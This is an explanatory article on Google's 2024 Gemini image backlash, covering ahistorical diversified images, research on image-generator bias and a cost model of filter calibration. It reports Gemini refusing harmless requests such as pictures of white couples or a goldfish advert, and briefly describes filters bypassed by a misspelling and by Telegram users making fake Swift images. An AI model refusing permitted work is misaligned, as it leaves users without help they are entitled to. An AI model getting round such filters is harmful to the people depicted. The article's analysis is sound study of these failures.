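# The 2024 Gemini image backlash and its effect on AI safeguards

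## What happened to Gemini's images of people in February 2024?

In February 2024 Google launched an image generator inside its chatbot, Gemini, and three weeks later stopped it from drawing people. Users who asked for historical figures had received people of the wrong race or sex: Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War, Founding Fathers of the United States who were not white, and a woman as pope. Others who asked for a picture of a white person had received a refusal with an explanation about stereotypes. Critics had often blamed AI companies for failing to block harmful output, but this time they blamed Google for measures it had added to prevent harm. Google apologised and agreed that those measures had gone wrong.

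### The chatbot and its safeguards

Gemini began as Bard, which Google released in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT and labelled an "early experiment". In February 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024), Google dropped the label, renamed the product and began charging just under $20 a month for a version that ran on its most advanced model. Google had added image generation on 1 February, a week before the name change. The feature was free and available in English in most countries, according to Google's *Bard’s latest updates*.

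When a user asked the chatbot for a picture, a separate model, Imagen 2, produced it. Imagen 2 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps until the result fits a written description.

A *safeguard* is any measure a developer adds to stop a model from producing harmful, offensive or biased output. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* lists several: guardrails against violent, offensive or sexually explicit pictures, filters against pictures of named people, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Many safeguards work by *refusal*, where the model, or a filter around it, declines a request. Refusing a harmless request is called an *over-refusal*.

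*Diversification* is a different kind of safeguard, in which the developer steers an image generator to vary the race or sex of the people it shows. Developers do this because generators tend to amplify the stereotypes in their training data. Without filters, generators are more likely to show lighter-skinned men when a prompt asks for a person, according to earlier studies that the Associated Press cited in a report carried by Quartz. *Under-diversification* means showing only one group when the prompt leaves race and sex open, as "farmer" does. *Over-diversification* means varying a trait that the prompt already settles, such as the sex of a pope, which makes the image false. Neither of Google's launch posts mentioned that the company was using diversification.

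Google had reasons to be careful. In 2015 its Photos app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google responded by stopping the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, monkey or ape, including the animals themselves, and that block was still in place in February 2024, according to a New York Times article republished by the Bangkok Post. In 2022 Google declined to release a public demo of the first Imagen, partly because its own researchers had warned of harassment, misinformation and social bias. ChatGPT's success then increased the pressure to release such products, according to an Associated Press report on TRT World.

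### The images that spread

The complaints began in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee posted on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, and attached results for prompts such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman". Robertson reported in The Verge on 21 February, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, that right-wing accounts took up the criticism and extended it to historical figures.

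In the most widely shared example, the account @EndofWokeness posted what appeared to be Gemini's answer to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father. It showed a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Elon Musk, who owns X and runs a competing AI company, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson amplified the post, according to a Washington Post report in the Anchorage Daily News (2024). The New York Post asked for "an image of a pope" and received a Southeast Asian woman and a Black man in vestments, according to The Week's *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?*. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024), published in Fortune, reproduced a post by another user who complained that asking for more historical accuracy had made the Founding Fathers less accurate.

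A user asked Gemini for a picture of a German soldier in 1943, and Gemini refused. When he asked again with the misspelling "Solidier", Gemini produced a false picture, showing several people of colour in German uniform. Whatever blocked the first request seems to have depended on its exact wording, though one exchange is weak evidence of how the filter worked.

Users also complained that Gemini drew Chinese couples and Black couples on request but would not draw white ones. In screenshots that the Bangkok Post described, Gemini replied that it could not make images "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", a reason that would have ruled out the Chinese and Black couples too. Journalists at Fox News Digital tried the request several times before the pause and got much the same answer each time. One reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, was that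 a picture of a white person "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race".

Gemini also refused some requests that were not about white people as such. VentureBeat reported that it had declined to show German soldiers of the 1930s, and that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had pointed to its refusal to draw a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989. LeCun saw this as an argument for open models, whose users can set their own safeguards or use none.

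### How much reporters could confirm

Most of the evidence was screenshots on social media, which do not prove what users typed to get the images. The Associated Press could not independently verify the prompts. The New York Times exchanged messages with the man who posted the images of soldiers, but he declined to give his full name.

Robertson's tests, the best check from that week, gave mixed results. On a desktop computer, Gemini refused to draw Nazi-era German soldiers, but a colleague using the mobile app got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. A request for a US senator from the 1800s produced results that Gemini described as "diverse", including women of colour, although no woman sat in the Senate until 1922. A request for "the Founding Fathers", however, produced group portraits of almost exclusively white men.

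The viral post may still be genuine despite that last result, because Robertson may have tested Gemini after Google had already changed it. VentureBeat reported that some users saw its historical images become more accurate during the controversy. Still, the evidence for the Founding Fathers images is mainly the posts themselves, so it is weaker than the evidence for the soldier images and the refusals.

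These tests also don't show how often Gemini went wrong, because people post the strange results and not the ordinary ones. The claim that Gemini would not show white people at all is false, since Robertson's request for "an American woman" returned two women who looked white. She also pointed out that this prompt differs from the one for a soldier. An all-white set makes historical sense for the German army of 1943, but no single racial mix is correct for a handful of invented American women. Some of the anger was therefore about factual errors, and some was about a choice on which people could reasonably disagree.

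Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, objected to any talk of "white erasure". His research had largely found the opposite pattern in such models. He supported the pause but told the Associated Press that he found it hard to reconcile its speed with the slow response to evidence that models erase marginalised people. His point is about image generators in general, so it is not evidence against the specific failures that reporters reproduced in Gemini.

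### Google's first answers and the pause

Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, replied on X on Wednesday 21 February. He acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and said that Google was working to fix them immediately. He defended diversification, writing that Google designed its image tools to reflect a global user base and would continue to do so for open-ended prompts such as a person walking a dog. He added that historical prompts needed more nuance and that Google would tune the system further for them. In a shorter statement the same day, Google said the wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here". Krawczyk and Google both treated the problem as one of historical accuracy and did not mention the refusals.

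The next day, Thursday 22 February, Google announced that it would pause the generation of images of people and release an improved version soon. The pause covered more than historical images. When the Associated Press asked Gemini for images of people of any kind, or even just a big crowd, the chatbot replied that Google was working to improve the feature and would announce when it returned.

### The two faults

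Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google's search engine and, at the time, for Gemini, gave the fullest account on Friday 23 February. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), he named two separate faults.

The first fault was that Google's tuning to make Gemini show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". The images of the soldiers and the senators are examples of this fault. Raghavan still supported the aim, writing that someone who asks for football players may well want a mix of people. But he said that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog", or people in a particular historical setting should get what the prompt describes.

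The second problem was over-refusal. Raghavan wrote that, over time, the model "became way more cautious than we intended" and declined some prompts entirely because it wrongly treated "very anodyne" requests as sensitive.

The two faults need different fixes, although the same critics complained of both and took both as signs of the same politics. Fixing the first requires a system that can distinguish prompts that leave a person's race and sex open, such as "a farmer", from those that don't, such as "a pope". The second requires fewer refusals. A hurried fix for one can worsen the other. If a developer blocks every prompt about Nazi Germany, the system will stop producing Black Wehrmacht soldiers, but it will also refuse a history teacher's request. On 21 February Gemini was refusing some historical requests on the desktop while still producing ahistorical images of female senators, so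 users could encounter both faults within a few minutes. It is not known whether Google had tightened the refusals that week in response to the complaints.

Raghavan's explanation has gaps. He did not say how a three-week-old feature had grown more cautious "over time". He wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, but general over-caution does not explain why Gemini would draw a Black couple and not a white one. Casey Newton's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, published in his newsletter Platformer the day before Raghavan's post, had attributed the refusals to the chatbot rewriting users' prompts to add diversity. Newton also suspected a bug and not a policy. If he was right about the cause, the two faults were more closely connected than Raghavan's account suggested.

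Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Gemini could generate images of people again, but said he could not promise that it would never produce embarrassing or offensive results. He partly blamed hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things. Although this is a fair warning about chatbots, it poorly describes the first fault, which by his own account came from deliberate tuning. Ghosh was disappointed by the disclaimer and thought accurate or inoffensive results were a fairly modest standard for a company with Google's data and experience.

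### The complaints move to text

The backlash continued after Google switched off the pictures, as users began posting Gemini's written answers over the weekend of 24 and 25 February. In the best-known example, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk posting memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society, and its reply began that it was "not possible to say definitively". It gave a similar answer when asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Kleinman's BBC article *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* reported that Gemini also said it would "never" be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and that Jenner herself disagreed. According to NDTV's *Gemini AI's Stance On Elon Musk And Hitler Shocks Internet* (2024), users also said that Gemini had cited "ethical concerns" when it declined to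 write a job advert for an oil and gas company and an advert for a goldfish.

The statistician Nate Silver wrote on 25 February that he had replicated one of these answers, and Ben Thompson reprinted the post in his newsletter Stratechery. The Wall Street Journal tried the Hitler and Stalin questions on the paid version the next day and could not reproduce the answers, though Google may have changed them in between. A Google spokesperson, quoted by NDTV via The Telegraph, called one reported answer "appalling and inappropriate" and said an update would remove it, but it is unclear which answer the spokesperson meant. Yash Sheth, a former Google employee who co-founded an AI company, told the Journal that rival chatbots could give similarly controversial answers to similar prompts.

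Raghavan's post dealt only with images, and the two faults it identified only partly explain the complaints about text. Refusing to help sell a goldfish is clearly over-refusal. In the Hitler answer, Gemini did respond but would not commit to a judgement that almost everyone shares, probably because the question was phrased like a contested comparison. Thompson saw a consistent political viewpoint across all these answers, which would mean the problem was Google's culture rather than a badly set filter. Critics had already picked out the examples he listed, so they cannot show how Gemini answered political questions in general.

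By Monday 26 February investors had begun to react, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, soon told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable". The earlier scandal over the gorilla label had led Google to block more, but this one gave Google and its rivals a reason to block less. It is a separate question whether the backlash changed how cautious later systems were. The answer may differ for inaccurate diversification and excessive refusals, because a developer can correct how its system depicts popes, for example, without changing how many requests it refuses, and vice versa.

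## How did a safeguard against stereotypes produce false history?

Google designed Gemini to vary the people it drew because image generators otherwise tend to draw the same few kinds of people. A prompt such as "a person" or "a doctor" doesn't specify race, sex or age, so the model picks whatever its training made likely. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, where some groups appear more often than others and in different roles.

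### What the generators drew by default

In an early study, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Microsoft researchers Naik and Nushi (2023) gave prompts built around the word "person" to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and to Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download. They took 50 images of people from each model and had three crowd workers label every image. At least 70% of each model's images showed someone who looked white. 70% of the people in DALL-E 2's images were men, while 66% of those in Stable Diffusion's were women. With only 50 images per model, chance alone could move a figure of 70% by about 13 percentage points either way.

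Naik and Nushi also compared the models' images of occupations with US labour statistics. DALL-E 2 drew no Black workers for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none for 37%. The share of women came within five percentage points of the official figure for only eight of 43 occupations in DALL-E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion. Both models also reproduced a stereotype by drawing far too few white housekeepers and childcare workers.

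How light the default looks depends partly on how it is measured. In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) measured skin tone instead of race, using software that corrected for lighting and matched each face to a ten-point scale. Faces from the three models they tested, including Stable Diffusion, clustered around points 5 and 6, so very light and very dark skin were both rare. This is compatible with Naik and Nushi's result because the category "white" covers many shades. Both teams found a narrow range of people.

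Google's researchers had found stereotypes in the company's own image generator less than two years before it launched image generation in Gemini. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced the first Imagen, reported an overall bias towards lighter skin and a tendency to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The researchers called this assessment preliminary, but it contributed to the decision to withhold a public demo. The training data was another reason, because an audit of one dataset they had used had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They warned against using such generators in any public product without close attention to the training data.

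Cleaning the training data would help, but it would not be enough. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) found that the vast majority of faces from a later version of Stable Diffusion were white men, and that some of the model's biases were stronger than those in its training data. Cleaning can also add bias. OpenAI reported in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that after it removed graphic and explicit pictures from the training data, its models sometimes drew more men and fewer women. It later explained that women are overrepresented in the sexual images that such filters remove. So developers who wanted more varied pictures had reason to intervene after preparing the data as well.

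### Ways of adding diversity

The simplest method changes the prompt. A developer can append a fixed phrase asking for people of different backgrounds, or use *prompt rewriting*, in which a language model changes the user's request before the image model receives it. "A doctor" might become "a South Asian woman who is a doctor" for one image and "an elderly Black man who is a doctor" for the next. This takes few resources and works with any generator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *FAIRFLOW* that its weakness is that it acts entirely outside the image model and depends on how well that model follows instructions.

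Image models often follow such instructions badly. Naik and Nushi found that at least 9% of DALL-E 2's images for "black mail carrier" showed white people. Adding "female" to "announcer" produced mostly East Asian women, so correcting one skew created another. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a recent model, Qwen-Image, still had trouble following such instructions. They tested it on scenes chosen because its default followed a stereotype. Where that default was strongest, the model produced the stereotypical trait in 97% of images when users asked for it, but the opposite trait in only 54% when they asked for that instead. When asked for a woman working as a mover, it drew a man in every sampled image.

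A developer can instead steer the model while it generates an image. At each step, a diffusion model such as Imagen 2 holds a numerical representation of the unfinished image. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as looking older or looking female, and shift the representation in that direction. Chen and colleagues do this in only a few layers of the network, to avoid changing the rest of the picture. A related method changes the numerical form of the prompt before generation begins, but Chen and colleagues warn that this can distort what the user asked for.

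The developer has to choose a target for the steering, and researchers often choose equal shares for each group. *Debias Anything* (2026) describes one such method, which cut a measure of the gap between the actual and intended racial mix from 0.606 to 0.008 on a model that generates faces. That is impressive engineering, but equal racial shares are the wrong target for a picture of the Continental Congress.

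Fine-tuning changes the model itself through extra training. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that its trainers want. Before training, an automatic classifier labelled the people in most of the model's images as white. Afterwards, sets of 16 images for prompts such as "underwriter" spread across all five racial groups in the test. Chen and colleagues object that fine-tuning is expensive, must be repeated for each new fairness goal, and can damage the model's other abilities.

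None of these methods determines when it should be used, so a developer has to add that judgement separately. Prompt rewriting is an obvious place to add it because a language model already processes the request.

### What OpenAI had already tried

In July 2022, OpenAI's post *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that applied only when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. The post did not explain how the technique worked or say whether OpenAI had tested it on historical prompts such as "a Founding Father", which can imply race and gender without stating them.

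Outside researchers found that the measure worked for prompts about occupations, which OpenAI had presumably targeted, but not far beyond them. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) reported that DALL-E produced people with a range of skin tones when asked for various occupations. However, prompts that mentioned Africa still produced images of poverty, and "a happy couple" still produced heterosexual couples. Bianchi and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had concentrated on occupations because researchers had studied bias there the most.

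OpenAI published much more about DALL-E 3, which it connected to ChatGPT in October 2023. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in images from an early trial tended to be white, young and female. In response, OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting users' prompts so that it would describe a wider variety of people when a request didn't specify their traits. OpenAI called such requests "ungrounded" and tested whether ChatGPT changed the right prompts and what mix of people it added.

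OpenAI also compared several versions of the rewriting step, testing how closely each one's output matched the company's ideal. The version with the original instructions scored 60.8, and the version with adjusted instructions scored 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Although a more accurate safeguard was available, OpenAI released the simpler version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

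The same document lists the risks of the approach. Rewriting could change what a prompt meant, and early versions added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to nonhuman things. OpenAI also conceded that its default mix might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". It disclosed these problems publicly four months before the Gemini episode.

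### What Google confirmed about Gemini

Google has confirmed less about its own method. Raghavan blamed the false images on "tuning" but did not say what Google had tuned. Outsiders such as Newton assumed that Gemini was secretly rewriting prompts.

Hidden prompt rewriting is a good guess about Gemini, because Gemini was a chatbot that passed requests to a separate image model, and OpenAI had used prompt rewriting in the same arrangement a few months earlier. Raghavan's word "tuning" is consistent with this guess, since OpenAI's system card uses it for changes to the written instructions that ChatGPT followed. But the word could equally mean fine-tuning Imagen 2, or some combination of methods. The rest of the argument does not depend on which method Google used, because any of them would fail in the same way if applied without checking the context.

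### Why a random mix fails on a historical prompt

A made-up example shows how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose a generator picks one of four racial groups at random for each image, with equal chances, and a user asks for "a German soldier in 1943". Suppose also that only one of the four groups fits. Each image then has a 75% chance of being wrong. If the user receives four images, all four are right only when the generator picks the fitting group every time:

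(1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%

The set therefore contains at least one error 99.6% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, since Raghavan's post gave no proportions for Gemini, but they show why a user could have gotten an absurd result without much persistence.

Turning down the diversification does not solve this. If the generator picked the historically accurate group for 85% of images, about 48% of four-image sets would still contain at least one error. Pictures of "a farmer" would also become less varied, even though the safeguard was meant to diversify them and an equal mix of the four groups produces no factual error there.

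### Measuring the cost in accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoFaiR, a benchmark meant to measure this kind of error. It has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each names a historical event, a group of participants, and the racial groups or sexes that took part. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and then labelled the participants using passages from Wikipedia. Two volunteers checked 130 of the cases by hand and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

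Wan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw the participants, first with a plain prompt and then with each of two added phrases. One phrase asked for people from diverse groups, and the other said, roughly, that anyone could hold the role whatever their skin colour or race. They could not include Gemini because Google had switched off its ability to generate images of people.

An automatic classifier then sorted each face into one of seven racial groups, and the researchers computed four scores. The first is how well the picture matches history on which group was the largest. The next is how well it matches on which groups were present at all, and a third, called F1, also judges the groups present but weighs false inclusions against omissions. The last is excess diversity, the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, as a percentage of the seven possible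 groups. For that score, zero is best. These are the results for DALL-E 3 on race:

| Prompt given to DALL-E 3 | Largest group (%) | Groups present (%) | F1 (%) | Excess diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 77.38 | 64.90 | 60.03 | 18.98 |
| Plus "diverse groups" phrase | 72.29 | 56.63 | 51.94 | 28.44 |
| Same phrase plus retrieved facts | 78.18 | 68.55 | 62.85 | 14.95 |
| Plus "whatever their race" phrase | 72.15 | 56.39 | 51.62 | 31.01 |
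| Same phrase plus retrieved facts | 81.06 | 69.46 | 63.30 | 14.40 |

Both phrases made the pictures less accurate on every measure. Converted to a number of groups, the last column shows that DALL-E 3 already included about 1.3 racial groups too many per image on average with the plain prompt, and the added phrases raised this to 2.0 and 2.2. Some of the excess in the plain images may come from the classifier, because misreading a single face adds a group. It may also come from OpenAI's own diversification, if that was active in the version the researchers used.

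The fall in the first column, from 77% to 72%, is worse than it looks because the formula gives credit for each of the seven groups on which the picture and the record agree. If the picture shows a different largest group from the one in the record, the two still agree on the other five groups, and the image scores 71%. A score in the low 70s is therefore close to what a model would get by choosing the wrong group nearly every time.

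Wan and colleagues then tested a fix that keeps the diversity phrase but adds facts. Their system searches Wikipedia for passages about who took part in the event. A language model works out from these passages which groups were involved and writes this into the prompt before DALL-E 3 draws the picture. All four scores were better with the retrieved facts than with the plain prompt.

This is encouraging, but the test favours the repair. The system searched Wikipedia the same way the researchers had when writing the answer key, so it was partly looking up the answers. The benchmark also contains only historical events, and the phrases were cruder than OpenAI's method, which changed only prompts that left a trait unspecified. The test shows what happens when a developer diversifies everything, which may or may not be what Google did.

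Two other variants suggest that a language model needs to be told that history takes priority, even when it knows the history. When the model relied on its own knowledge instead of Wikipedia, its score for the groups present was 66% with one phrase and 61% with the other, compared with 69% for both with retrieval. When the researchers only told it to think step by step, its accuracy on race returned to roughly that of the plain prompt. But they also describe how a model can correctly work out that only men took part in an event and then plan how to change that, because the diversity phrase is still in its instructions.

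### How a filter comes to refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal has a different cause, though it can also come from ignoring context. Developers often filter requests to catch harmful ones before an image model draws anything. OpenAI's protections for DALL-E 3 included lists of blocked words, classifiers that checked the conversation, refusals by ChatGPT and a classifier that checked the finished picture. Checking text takes little compute, but the words in a request are often a poor guide to what the user wants.

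The words "white" and "Black" appear in racist requests and also in harmless ones, such as Raghavan's examples of a white veterinarian and a Black teacher. A filter that reacts to these words will block both harmless requests and miss a racist caricature described without naming a race. OpenAI's testers found the same weakness with violence, where a user could ask for "red liquid" instead of blood. The misspelt request for a German "Solidier" fits this pattern.

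However, a filter that flagged all race words equally would not explain why Gemini refused requests for images of white couples but not Black ones. The filter may have learned to flag "white" more readily, perhaps because the word appeared often in the examples of racist requests used to train it. Or an instruction to vary people's race may have conflicted with requests that specified it, causing the chatbot to decline. Both explanations are conjectures, and Gemini's stated reasons don't settle the question, because a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal may not describe what caused it. In one case reported by TRT World, its stated reason was to avoid the "trivialization of sensitive topics", which is too vague to identify a cause.

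OpenAI's work on filtering sexual images did not concern race, but it is evidence that developers can refuse fewer harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones. OpenAI first trained its classifier on labels taken mainly from the prompts, and found that prompts marked unsafe could still produce safe pictures. It then cleaned the labels using the images themselves and made several other improvements. On one test set, the share of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. On images from the early trial, the share of sexual images it caught rose from 73.5% to 93.9%.

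### Do fairness and accuracy conflict?

Some researchers think factual accuracy and fairness inherently conflict. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), which cites the Gemini images as its motivation, demonstrates mathematically that a model cannot maximise both. For example, if 90% of the people in a historical role belonged to one group, a set of pictures can match that proportion or show every group equally, but not both.

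This is correct for a single prompt, but it matters only if someone wants both accuracy and fairness from that prompt, and hardly anyone wants an even mix of races in the Wehrmacht. The same work separates questions that call for facts from everyday situations that call for fairness. A generator that makes this distinction can draw popes as men and farmers as people of any race or gender without losing much accuracy or fairness. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) also treats too much diversity and too little as separate errors, and tests generators for both. The facts about the soldiers, the senators and the pope were settled and easy to look up. The conflict in those cases came from ignoring context, and Google could have avoided it without abandoning diversification.

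Prompts are harder to handle when the user leaves race and sex open but the real population is skewed. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares images with US census data. It counts the pictures of software developers as relatively accurate because they show few Black and Hispanic people, as is true of the industry. An AI company aiming for equal shares would call the same pictures biased. Naik and Nushi used labour statistics in a similar way, but cautioned that matching them does not make a model fair, since the real distribution also reflects bias. More accurate data will not settle whether images should match the real population or show groups in equal shares.

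Equal shares can also be a strange goal when the prompt is unflattering. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) reports that one version of Stable Diffusion answered "thug" with four Black faces. When a Mistral language model rewrote the prompt, Stable Diffusion produced four white men. When ChatGPT rewrote it, the group was more varied and included one woman. The paper argues that diversity should not mean showing more women in criminal scenes than the statistics support, and notes that women make up only 5.6% of people in jail in Germany. Few people would object to following statistics for "thug", but a developer who does that and uses equal shares for "CEO" is making a moral choice that some users will likely disagree with.

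Some historical cases are also uncertain. A system can look up who sat in the US Senate in 1850, but it will have more trouble with a crowd in a medieval port, where a varied picture might be right and an all-white one the stereotype. *Synthetic History* (2025) compared generated scenes from different periods with a language model's estimates of who would plausibly have been present, but warned that such estimates are coarse and no substitute for historical records.

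## How did the backlash make caution costly?

Before February 2024, refusing a harmless request usually had very little consequence for an AI company. The user rephrased the request or gave up, and the press didn't cover it, whereas a harmful output could bring weeks of bad press. In the Gemini episode, the press covered both the refusals and the false pictures. As a result, Google lost market value and faced attacks on its staff and political trouble that came to include a congressional subpoena.

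### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 4.4% on Monday 26 February 2024, after users had posted Gemini's written answers over the weekend. That day, BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* put the loss at more than $70 billion, and a later Bloomberg analysis carried by TechCentral put it at $80 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* covered a longer period, from the pause on Thursday 22 February into the following week, and reported a fall of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion.

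The $80 billion was a paper loss, and none of the reports identified lost sales. A one-day fall shows that investors, on balance, expected less from the company than they had the day before. The S&P 500 fell 0.4% that Monday and the Nasdaq 0.1%, according to Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/26/2024* (2024). Subtracting the market's decline leaves a fall of roughly four percentage points specific to Alphabet.

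It is harder to say what investors were reacting to. Google had announced the pause on Thursday and Raghavan had explained it on Friday, yet most of the 5.4% fall came on Monday. By then investors had also seen the complaints about Gemini's text answers, and Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, had warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI". He argued that if users grew concerned about Google's "hallucinations and bias", competitors would have an opening in search just as AI was changing how people look things up. TechCentral put the expected search revenue at stake that year at nearly $200 billion.

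That worry is about competence, and investors had shown it before. In February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% in a day, erasing more than $100 billion in market value, according to Time. The fall followed doubts about the accuracy of Bard, which had made a factual mistake about a space telescope in a demonstration. Nobody accused Bard of being too careful, yet the fall was considerably larger than the one a year later. The share price is therefore good evidence that the Gemini episode hurt Google, but not that investors objected to safeguards themselves.

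The loss did not last. On 18 March Alphabet's shares rose 4.6% after a report that Apple might license Gemini, according to Kiplinger's *Stock Market Today*. The rise was about as large as the 4.4% fall the scandal had caused. On 26 April the company closed at a market value of $2.15 trillion, about 20% above its value before the pause. The Edge Malaysia credited strong cloud revenue, a new dividend and a $70 billion share buy-back.

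None of those causes involved pictures of people, and Alphabet might have been worth even more without the episode. But the recovery makes it hard to argue that investors saw lasting damage. When fears about AI set off another sell-off in May 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted that the stock had rebounded from earlier losses. Liedtke (2026) reported in *Google shares hit all-time high on blowout earnings* that the company was worth $4.4 trillion by April 2026.

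### Pressure on Pichai and Krawczyk

Some critics wanted people at Google to lose their jobs. In his Stratechery essay, Ben Thompson called for Google to remove employees who wanted to use its power for a political programme, along with the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai". Om Malik, another technology writer, also called for Pichai to go. ITPro's *Sundar Pichai could be on the ropes at Google* was more sympathetic to Pichai, who kept his job. It described him as caught between chasing a competitor and avoiding a botched launch.

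Jack Krawczyk, the product lead who had answered the first complaints, fared worse. Screenshots of his old posts went viral, including one from 2018 that insisted white privilege was real, according to Fox Business' *Google Gemini backlash exposes comments from employees*. Hetzner's *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (2024) reported that Musk called him "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist". After online harassment, Krawczyk removed identifying details from his profiles and made some accounts private, but kept working on Gemini, according to Newsio's *Google Gemini product lead retreats from social media* (2024).

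Managers at other companies may well have paid more attention to what happened to Krawczyk than to the fall in the share price, since share prices recover. Critics searched through years of his old posts to find a motive. Setting a safeguard too strictly could now hurt a manager's career, as setting one too loosely always could.

The press coverage was heavy, and much of it was about politics. The New York Post put the story on its front page. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reported that conservative commentators and others were accusing Google of bias against white people. Nate Silver called the launch "among the most disastrous product rollouts in the history of Silicon Valley", which looks exaggerated now. Hetzner placed the episode among American disputes over diversity programmes that had already involved Harvard and the beer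 brand Bud Light. Because of these disputes, the story already had an audience, and the same errors might have harmed Google less in a quieter year or in another country.

Google first admitted historical inaccuracy and excessive caution. Then, in a memo of 27 February, Pichai wrote that some responses "have offended our users and shown bias". A rival trying to learn from Google's mistake could have picked any of these three diagnoses, and each would have called for a different fix.

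### Earlier scandals punished too little caution

The best-known scandals before Gemini pushed companies to block more. After the Google Photos scandal of 2015, Google blocked the gorilla label. This must have frustrated some people searching their pictures for gorillas, but their frustration never caused a scandal, so Google had little reason to risk lifting the block.

Microsoft had a similar experience in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversations with users. Some users set out to teach it abuse. Tay was soon posting racist remarks and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised. The lesson for developers was that a system open to the public needs protection against people trying to make it misbehave.

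The most recent of these scandals came about a week before Google launched Gemini's image generator. In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread from the forum 4chan to X, where one post reportedly had more than 47 million views before X removed it. Members of a Telegram group had been discussing ways around the filters on Microsoft's image tools, including Designer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the images "alarming and terrible". The White House expressed concern, and US senators introduced a bill that would let victims sue. Microsoft tightened Designer to prevent further abuse.

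Google knew this history and was trying to avoid repeating it when it caused the opposite kind of scandal. Raghavan's post said the company had tuned Gemini to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people.

The two kinds of error are not equally serious. The fake images of Swift degraded a real person, and she could do little to stop them. A user who could not get a picture of a white couple went without it and perhaps felt insulted. But a company's response depends on how much an error hurts the company, which may differ a great deal from how much it harms others.

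### A simple model of the choice

A small model shows how a scandal of this sort could change a safeguard. Suppose a developer wants to keep this sum as low as possible:

Expected cost = (harmful outputs released × cost of each) + (harmless requests blocked × cost of each)

The consequences considered here are those for the developer, including bad publicity, lost customers and legal trouble. The developer controls the *calibration* of its filter, meaning how much harmful output it lets through and how much harmless output it blocks.

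As a made-up example, suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. A strict filter misses 1% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones, so it releases 10 harmful outputs and blocks 10,000 harmless requests. A loose filter misses 3% and wrongly blocks 2%, so it releases 30 harmful outputs and blocks 2,000 harmless requests.

Switching from the strict filter to the loose one adds 20 harmful outputs and prevents 8,000 wrong refusals. The loose filter is therefore better whenever one harmful output is less than 400 times as bad as one wrong refusal.

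Suppose that before the scandal a harmful output costs 1,000 units and a wrong refusal costs 1. The ratio is 1,000, well above 400, so the developer chooses the strict filter. Then a scandal makes each wrong refusal five times as costly. The ratio drops to 200 and the loose filter wins:

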